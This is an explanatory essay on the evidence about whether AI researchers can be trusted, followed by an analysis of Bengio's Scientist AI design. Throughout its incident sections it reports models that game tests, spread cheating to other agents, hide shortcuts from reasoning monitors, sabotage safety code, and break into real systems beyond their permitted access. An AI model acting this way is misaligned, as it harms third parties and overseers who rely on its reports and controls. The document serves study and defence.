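Experiments can test each step of the argument against using untrusted AI researchers. They can check whether one model's traits pass to another through training data, whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways, and whether copies of a model pick up bad habits from each other. Several real incidents in 2026 have added to the evidence.

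Most of the misconduct found so far involved models going too far to finish an assigned task. Evidence that models have lasting hidden aims is much weaker. A careless AI can produce false results or damage other people's systems, but deliberately tampering with a successor requires an aim that outlasts the task. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic similarly limited "sabotage" to a model's own actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding faults such as flattering users or writing code only to pass a test. Anthropic argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage.

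### Traits that pass through training data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher is obsessed with cats and writes numbers such as 845, 778 and 982. The student sometimes picks up the obsession and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

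When the animal was an owl, the student named it as its favourite in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. The effect also appeared with a teacher trained to be misaligned, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A person reading the data would have found nothing wrong.

The explanation depends on the teacher and student having started with the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's training changed those parameters by a small amount d, which is a list with one number per parameter. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, its first small training step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is:

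d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher along d, whatever the data are about. This calculation applies only if the two models started with the same parameters. The experimental results were consistent with this, because the trait did not pass between models built on different base models (a base model is the product of the first stage of training).

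This reduces the danger, because a successor trained from scratch probably won't pick up an older model's preferences from unrelated data. Preferences could still pass between versions of one model that differ only in their later training, and companies release many of those.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. The calculation above doesn't rule this out, because it gives only the direction of the change, which might be too small to notice with other methods. Researchers had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also found it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results there. If it does, the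 largest training runs, which adjust all the parameters, should be much less susceptible to the effect. Neither result applies to an AI that deliberately puts a back door into the data.

### Cheating that leads to other misconduct

Reward hacking, such as gaming a programming test, is more serious if it teaches an agent a general willingness to break rules. Anthropic tested whether this happens in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Claude's development that it could pass by cheating.

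The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time. This test is the closest experimental match to an AI researcher that undermines safety work.

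One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but it mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules more generally only when it goes against the model's instructions. If so, developers can reduce the wider misconduct by changing how they frame the training tasks.

Anthropic returned to the question after its models had broken into real systems during security tests in 2026. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, researchers describe deliberately training a large model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited, or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. (A training environment is a practice task together with the program that scores it.)

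In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked both its developer's systems and other organisations'. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and would give advice on biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. The researchers ran the same security simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change, but the researchers had picked all 80 environments for their flaws, so the model's exposure to flawed environments was unusually high.

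Flawed environments do get into normal training. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. By that spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from the automatic monitors.

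In February, the company had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to score well on a measure of honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff noticed both behaviors, went back to an earlier version and changed the training environments, but they might have missed a less obvious behavior.

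The model trained on the 80 environments seemed to pursue high scores, which is different from trying to influence models that don't exist yet. An AI researcher like this would be most dangerous when the score measured its own work. If a company rewarded it for making the next model pass safety tests, it might make the model pass without making it safe.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

If a company had hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, they would build on each other's work, so one agent's bad habit could spread to many others. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He recorded his predictions and methods before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting each agent once for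 every round it took part in.

Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents that obeyed these instructions either handed in a correct program and accepted that one test would fail, or pointed out that the test was wrong. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In most experiments, agents could also read a file of programs that teammates had submitted earlier, each labelled with whether an automatic check had accepted it.

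Vaid ran most of the experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. How often it cheated depended heavily on what it had seen:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone, with no teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |

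The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is far too large to be chance. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and a third of the agents that could read it cheated anyway. A company that caught nearly every bad submission could still have a problem if it left the rejected ones where other agents could find them. Vaid didn't test whether deleting them would help.

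Agents could have copied the cheats for two reasons. First, an accepted cheat may look like permission. In one experiment, agents with no teammates saw one extra sentence saying that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty file without the sentence. Second, a cheat gives agents working code for a test that no honest program can pass. Permission alone does not easily explain the copying, since most agents copied cheats that the automatic check had labelled as rejected.

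The agents could have acted for either reason without a hidden aim. They had conflicting information about what their employer wanted, and many followed the scoring system instead of the written rule. When Vaid added to the accepted cheat an admission that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Models also differed widely. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for Claude models generally. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

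To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose in every round, from 11% to 30%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

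On the second problem Vaid used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule instead of copying the planted cheat. The spread therefore depended strongly on the task, and two problems are too few to estimate how often a cheat would spread through a real company.

The habit also seems to last only while an agent remembers the cheat. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing from teammates to read. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting new conversations would remove most of the effect, unless the company later used the cheats as training data.

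Warnings from honest agents helped, particularly early on. With one cheater in the group and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. This gives companies a reason to run hidden tests before accepting any work, as Vaid recommends.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

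Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read it to look for cheating. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google accidentally punished a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

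Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its answers associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

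If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would rise from about 11 to about 46. A person who read only the reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts as before, but would see far less talk of hacking and might conclude that the training had worked.

Training reinforces whatever scores well, and here taking shortcuts raised the score while writing about them lowered it, so the model could have learned to leave them out of its reasoning without plotting anything. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

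Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. It found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning, and traced the problem to several configuration errors. It has since added technical measures to make a repeat less likely. Such errors matter more as AI systems write more of the training code, because an honest mistake by one model could make the next one harder to check.

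### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In each case, an outside partner had set up an exercise in which the model had to find information hidden on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the partner had left the connection open by mistake. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

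In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then reached a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model also broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it identified them as real.

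Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment was less favourable to them. The researchers reran the models from points in the record after editing the evidence they saw. When Opus 4.7 was given hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that a wrong assumption was a large part of the problem. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

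Anthropic calls these faults recklessness and biased reasoning. The models were too willing to do harm to finish the exercise, and they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as bad as these four. Much of that search relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, so an independent check would be valuable, and METR has agreed to do one. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but the monitors that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

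Google and OpenAI have had similar problems. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a security test in May (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating with each other before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. That collaboration is more worrying than the Anthropic cases for anyone planning to have AI agents supervise each other. But it doesn't prove that the agents shared a hidden aim, since a shared task can also lead agents to cooperate.

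These incidents are weak evidence about whether AI researchers would deliberately tamper with their successors, but stronger evidence about their judgement. A model that treats every clue as a reason to continue an attack might also treat experimental results as support for the answer it was asked to find. Models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did inflate their results.

### Unintended actions in ordinary work

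*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases that happened during work such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms. Someone could dismiss the break-ins because the testers had told the models to hack, but that objection does not apply to these cases.

The report groups Claude's actions into four types: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins,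 but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In most cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. According to a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The company also acknowledges that people give models vague tasks every day, so better instructions can't be the only protection.

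An AI agent doing research often runs into obstacles, such as a paywalled dataset, a used-up share of chips, or a safety check that keeps rejecting its code. Developers want the agent to keep trying when an experiment fails but stop when a rule blocks it. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages persistence in both situations unless developers also penalise rule-breaking. Anthropic has published examples of Claude breaking rules to finish tasks, but no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use, so outsiders can't tell whether it is rare.

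### Tests built to tempt a model

Companies also stage situations in which a model could do harm and see whether it does. Some results are reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Weakening the monitoring would be an obvious step for a model with hidden aims if it thought it could get away with it. They also report that, in rare cases during training, Argon tried to game its grading.

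The same model did much worse in an outside test in November. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, the safety firm Trajectory Labs asked Argon agents for official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents tried to get into the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some written as if by Epoch AI's staff.

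Both results can be true, because Google tested for sabotage of monitoring, while Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and forbade them to quit. The Trajectory Labs test is more realistic than it may seem, since people do accidentally set impossible tasks. But because the agents were ordered never to give up, the test is poor evidence of what Argon would do under normal instructions, and no evidence that Argon has aims of its own.

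Some staged tests check whether models act on motives of their own. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which models did so against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Their actions included altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. An AI researcher could do the same when working on its successor. The case studies are meant to give developers concrete behaviour to measure and guard against, so they show what can happen but not how often it would. Such behaviour can be reduced. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models resorted to blackmail in invented situations.

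A staged test can mislead because a model that recognises it may behave better than it otherwise would, or may treat the situation as a game and behave worse. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these runs don't show how often they would do the same on a real network.

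Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, a pass is much less informative than a failure. Suppose an honest model passes a test 99% of the time, and a scheming model passes 90% of the time because it usually notices the test. If a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming, a pass lowers that estimate to about 9%, while a failure raises it to about 53%. But if honest models also fail 10% of the time through carelessness, a failure is no evidence of scheming, and the estimate stays at 10%. Carelessness thus makes hidden aims harder to detect, in addition to the harm it does directly.

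Changing one detail at a time, as Anthropic did with the break-ins, can help to show why a model misbehaved. If the model stops when it learns that an action is unauthorised, it had probably misunderstood its task. If it carries on, it may be reckless or have another aim, and researchers can vary the reward or remove the task to find out which. This works best after an incident, when researchers know which behaviour to test. Anthropic had not foreseen misconduct this severe from its tests before release, partly because they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

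## How an AI without goals could do science

It is hard to tell a careless agent from a scheming one by testing its behaviour. Bengio wants to avoid the problem by building an AI that has no aims to hide. It would propose theories and estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the answers. The design has changed considerably since he first described it in 2023. Its safety case now includes a mathematical theorem, but nobody has tested the theorem's main assumptions.

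### From writing theories to answering questions

In a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio took as his model a physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. He described two neural networks. The first, the AI Scientist, would generate theories that explain the available data. The second, the AI Agent, would learn from the first how to answer questions. He called it an agent because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI because it had no goal, made no plans and could not answer questions directly.

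The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 has both a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. The 2026 version keeps both parts but centres on the inference machine. Much of the work since 2023 has therefore gone into arguing that the component Bengio once called an agent does not have to be one.

The 2025 paper argues that taking away either an AI's goals or its ways to act removes most of the danger of losing control of it. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to give a probability. A goal here means a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A program that estimates whether a photo shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it would gain one if its developers counted each mistake about cats twice.

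### Weighing competing theories

An AI trained in the ordinary way can learn just one explanation of the data even when others fit equally well. Suppose two theories explain everything observed so far about a new drug, and one of them predicts that the drug is deadly. A system that happens to learn only the other theory will confidently predict that the drug is safe. Scientist AI would keep both theories and average their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable one.

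The weights come from Bayes' rule:

probability of a theory given the data ∝ prior × probability of the data if the theory is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Scientist AI's prior favours simple theories, and every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior. A theory 3 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out one-eighth as probable. If it makes the observed data 16 times as probable as the rival does, it ends up twice as probable as the rival.

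Keeping many theories also allows a cautious rule for dangerous actions. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio's follow-up to the 2023 post, proposes rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. The true theory should be among the plausible ones, so if it predicts such harm, the rule blocks the action.

The rule can fail if the AI has overlooked the true theory, which Bengio considers the most serious kind of error. Including a wrong theory only makes the system too cautious, while missing the right one can make it confidently wrong. The omission is also hard to detect, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it for anyone to check. Bengio suggests making sure the AI considers the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would overlook only those that people had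 missed too. That would help a lot in medicine, but less in research on superhuman AI, where people have few well-tested theories to supply.

### Choosing an experiment

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The AI starts with data, generates competing theories and gives each a probability. It then suggests experiments that would help decide between the theories. People run or simulate an experiment and add the result to the data. The AI updates its probabilities, and the cycle starts again.

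Take the team whose model scored two points higher in mathematics after training on easy problems first. Suppose the team considers two explanations equally likely. Either the new order helps the model learn, or some test problems slipped into the training material and the new order put them near the end, where the model remembers them better.

The team can either test the old and new models on newly written problems, or repeat the training with different random numbers and use the old test again. In both cases, "yes" means that the new order wins by at least two points.

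The uncertainty about a yes-or-no result, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "yes". A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain result has none. The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty about its result now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the team knew which theory was true:

| | Newly written problems | Old test again |
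|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" if the order helps | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "yes" if problems leaked | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty now | 1.0000 bits | 0.9928 bits |
| Average uncertainty if the theory were known | 0.4690 bits | 0.9855 bits |
| Expected information | 0.53 bits | 0.007 bits |

The team would have to repeat the second experiment more than 70 times to expect as much information as from one run of the first. A "yes" on the new problems raises the probability that the order helps from 50% to 90%, while a "yes" on the old test raises it only to about 55%. The two results are almost equally hard to predict (1.0000 bits against 0.9928), so the team could hardly have told from that alone how much better the first experiment is.

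The calculation considers only the theories the AI already has. If the two-point gain were pure luck, it would probably vanish on the new problems, and the AI would wrongly conclude that test problems had leaked.

Real research offers far too many possible experiments to list and compare. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training one network on invented cases to estimate how informative an experiment would be. To create each case, the system would pick an experiment, choose a theory at random according to its probability, and generate a result that the theory predicts. A second network would then learn to propose experiments, favouring the informative ones. Another copy of Scientist AI would check the proposals and reject any dangerous or unethical ones.

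This part of the plan needs care, because a network trained to favour informative experiments has a kind of preference, and tampering with the source of its information might score well. The 2025 paper suggests excluding such tampering from the experiments the network may consider.

A newer overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), comes from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop these ideas. It describes a system that neither runs experiments nor looks for ones that would decide between theories. If two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages their predictions. On that account, people have to be the ones who want to find out which theory is right. They could still use the system's probabilities to calculate the gain from each experiment, as in the table.

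### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the current design, which starts with the training data. Most text records what somebody chose to write, which may be false or self-serving.

The new design would rewrite the data before training. A statement counts as a fact only if it records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Everything else becomes a claim with a source and a date. For example, the data would attribute the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards to the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, so the record would be true even though the claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a system trained this way would learn more about those people without necessarily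 coming to agree with them.

The sources matter when the system estimates whether a claim is true. Suppose a training trick has a 50% chance of working, and a laboratory reports success 80% of the time if the trick works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Three independent reports of success raise the probability that it works to 98.5%. If two of the reports just repeat the first, the probability is only 80%. A system given the same sentence three times without sources could not distinguish these cases.

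Whenever the data include someone's claim X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim, alongside others such as the author's motives. This gives it practice at judging truth even in fields with few direct measurements. People can then ask it whether X is true, as well as what an expert would say about X.

The system might instead learn that "X is true" means "most experts believe X". Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact explains more of the data, and does so more simply. A real fact has to fit with measurements, translations, contradictions and claims by people who never read each other. They present this as an assumption to test, and have not proved it. The reply is strongest where measurements exist. On questions where nobody has been able to check the experts, "true" and "widely believed" predict much the same text. Whether a new training method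 makes a model honest may be one of those questions.

### The Predictor

The central part of the 2026 design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and all the prepared data. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions about the real world, so the Predictor approximates it, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

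The Predictor can answer immediately or with the help of a second network, the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might generate the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true and uses those estimates to improve its answer. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates everything it generates.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if it gives the probability that its data support, whatever effect the answer may have. Such a Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or it has too little computing power.

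The Predictor's training would start from random parameters rather than from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. It would follow a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance: nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This excludes the usual practice of training a model on users' approval, as well as saving several versions during training and keeping the one that had the best effects in use. Developers may add later observations of what the answers led to to a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

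The rule still allows the Predictor to learn about consequences. It can learn to predict that a certain answer would start a panic, and training can correct that prediction if it disagrees with the posterior. The rule forbids training from favouring answers because they would start or prevent a panic.

The mathematical version of the rule involves relabelling possible futures, for example by swapping heads and tails for every fair coin toss that has not yet happened. The swap changes neither the past nor the probability of any future. If an AI preferred one future to the equally probable future it is swapped with, the swap would change its behaviour.

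The paper gives the example of a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line, where predicting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A Predictor that preferred +5 could push the marker right whenever it was below 5 and left whenever it was above. The rule prevents this, because a Predictor that favours right at one position must favour left by the same amount at the mirror-image position, and at zero it can't favour either direction. But the rule still allows a Predictor to steer the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse.

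They prove that the exact posterior satisfies the rule. Because its errors will be lopsided, a half-trained network almost certainly won't. They therefore require only that the training process treat mirror-image Predictors alike. They call this a strong requirement and say it is hard to test from a system's answers. They also say more work is needed to show how the plain rule about rewards relates to the mathematical one.

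### The check before release

A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how probable a specified harm would be if the answer went out and if it did not. If p₁ and p₀ are these two probabilities, the increase in risk is:

ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

If releasing an answer raises the probability of the harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the result is about 2.3. A threshold of 0.1 allows the odds of harm to rise by about 10%, so the guardrail would block this answer. A company could use the same check on actions proposed by an ordinary AI agent.

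The guardrail has a preference, which is to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people write the rule and can inspect it, unlike a preference hidden in a network's parameters. People also have to define harm, and when their definition is vague, the Predictor is supposed to account for every plausible reading of it.

If 100 answers each raise the odds of a harm by 5%, they all pass the check, but together they could multiply the odds by about 130. A working system would therefore also need a limit on total risk, which the paper leaves to future work. The formula also works only if withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true in a medical emergency.

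### What the theorem states

The guardrail is only as good as the Predictor behind it. A Predictor that consistently underestimated one kind of harm could let a whole series of dangerous answers through. The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Among randomly generated Predictors with about the same training error, some share is dangerous, and R is the largest that share gets at any level of error. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were at most one in a billion and C at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most R times C, or one in a million.

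The proof takes only a few lines. It sorts Predictors into groups by training error, applies the limit to each group and adds up the results. It is correct, but it adds little to its assumptions that R is very small and that C is not large enough to cancel this out. Bengio and colleagues argue for both assumptions but do not prove them, and say that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice.

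They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 important messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 Predictors would make all 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Real errors often share a cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 generally failed to recognise slow psychological harm, it might misjudge all 10,000 messages, and R would be at least 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that dangerous errors could be much more common if they lay in directions that barely affect the training error. The designers would try to prevent this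 by including many questions about harm in training.

The argument for a modest C is that training never rewards the effects of answers, so it gives no direct advantage to dangerous Predictors. But training could still favour them by accident. Their rarity among random networks is little reassurance by itself, because almost anything a trained network can do is extremely rare among random networks. Comparing Predictors with the same training error is meant to address this, but random networks with a very low error are so rare that nobody can collect a sample and count the dangerous ones.

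Experiments could at least disprove the assumptions. Researchers could train many Predictors, compare those with similar errors and search hard for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but the search might miss some, so finding none would not establish the claim.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually becomes safe too. This argument does not establish how much computing power is enough, and it does not cover the Predictors that a company might use before reaching that point.

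### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from a misaligned Predictor. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, although these could be just as deadly. It also excludes misuse, such as asking for help with a weapon.

The theorem measures danger against the posterior, not the real world. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior may give it a low probability, and a Predictor that repeats this low probability counts as safe. People could then be harmed even though the theorem is true. This matters for frontier research, where the worst hazards may be ones that nobody has recorded yet.

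The paper also describes what data preparation must achieve, but leaves open how to sort trillions of words into facts and claims. If a company used an ordinary language model to do this, the model could introduce errors into every later step or deliberately mark false claims as facts. The theorem assumes that nobody has selected the data to make the posterior itself harmful.

### Answers that change the world

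An AI that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If training rewarded accuracy over the long term, the AI could score well by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses a fixed set of past data, so nothing the Predictor causes can improve its score. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long-term scheme harder to carry out. They have proved only that the exact posterior does not favor one future over another when the two are mathematical mirror images. They argue, but have not proved, that a real training run would produce something close enough to that posterior.

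The rule may also be hard for a company to follow. Suppose a company trains a new Predictor each year and drops the designs that customers dislike. Each training run could comply with the rule, but over several years the company would be selecting Predictors for their effects on customers. The 2026 paper forbids this too, but to comply, a business would have to ignore much of what it learned from its customers.

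Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder case. Suppose an AI predicts how likely a bank is to fail. If it announces a low probability, depositors stay calm and the real probability is 5%. If it announces a high one, they withdraw their money and the real probability is 90%. Both 5% and 90% are then accurate predictions, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other, and the AI's choice could determine whether the bank fails.

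The 2025 solution is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The prediction then can't affect the bank, but it describes a slightly different world from the one in which people read it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is sceptical that an AI unable to model itself could still predict the world. The essay has a point, because people want predictions in order to use them, and the two worlds would differ more as more people relied on the system.

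The 2026 design drops this restriction and asks the Predictor what would happen if the scaffold announced each possible number. An answer q is consistent if:

q = probability of the event if the scaffold announces q

In the bank example, 5% and 90% both pass. The scaffold uses a written rule to choose between them, such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm. Sometimes no answer passes. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the announced chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the real chance might be 10% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one. The scaffold would then have to release the least inconsistent number or withhold the forecast.

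This is an improvement because it takes the choice away from the Predictor. The Predictor's target is also well defined, because each question about a possible announcement has its own posterior probability. But the method works only if the Predictor can accurately predict what would follow from announcements that nobody makes, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### A hidden agent

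Another objection is that a theory might explain all the data and also contain an agent with its own goals. The agent would make accurate predictions until it had a chance to pursue those goals.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a preference for simple theories counts against any theory that contains an agent with its own goals. Describing the agent's goals takes extra bits, and ten extra bits make a theory 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable before any data are considered. An elaborate agent would probably need many more. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions, so the theory would tend to fit the data less well.

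The calculation is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the penalty for extra bits is fixed while the reward for fitting the data grows with the amount of data. If a theory containing an agent made each observation just 1% more probable than its rival did, about 700 independent observations would cancel the 1,024-fold penalty. There is no obvious reason a hidden goal would improve predictions, but the data describe a world full of agents, so any good theory must already contain a way to describe them. Reusing that description might take few extra bits. The 2025 paper calls for more research on this threat.

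The 2026 paper adds that a theory about a malicious agent need not make the Predictor malicious, just as believing that a murderer is at work does not make a detective a murderer. If the data supported such a theory, people could find it by asking the system for its explanations, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the theory predicts harm.

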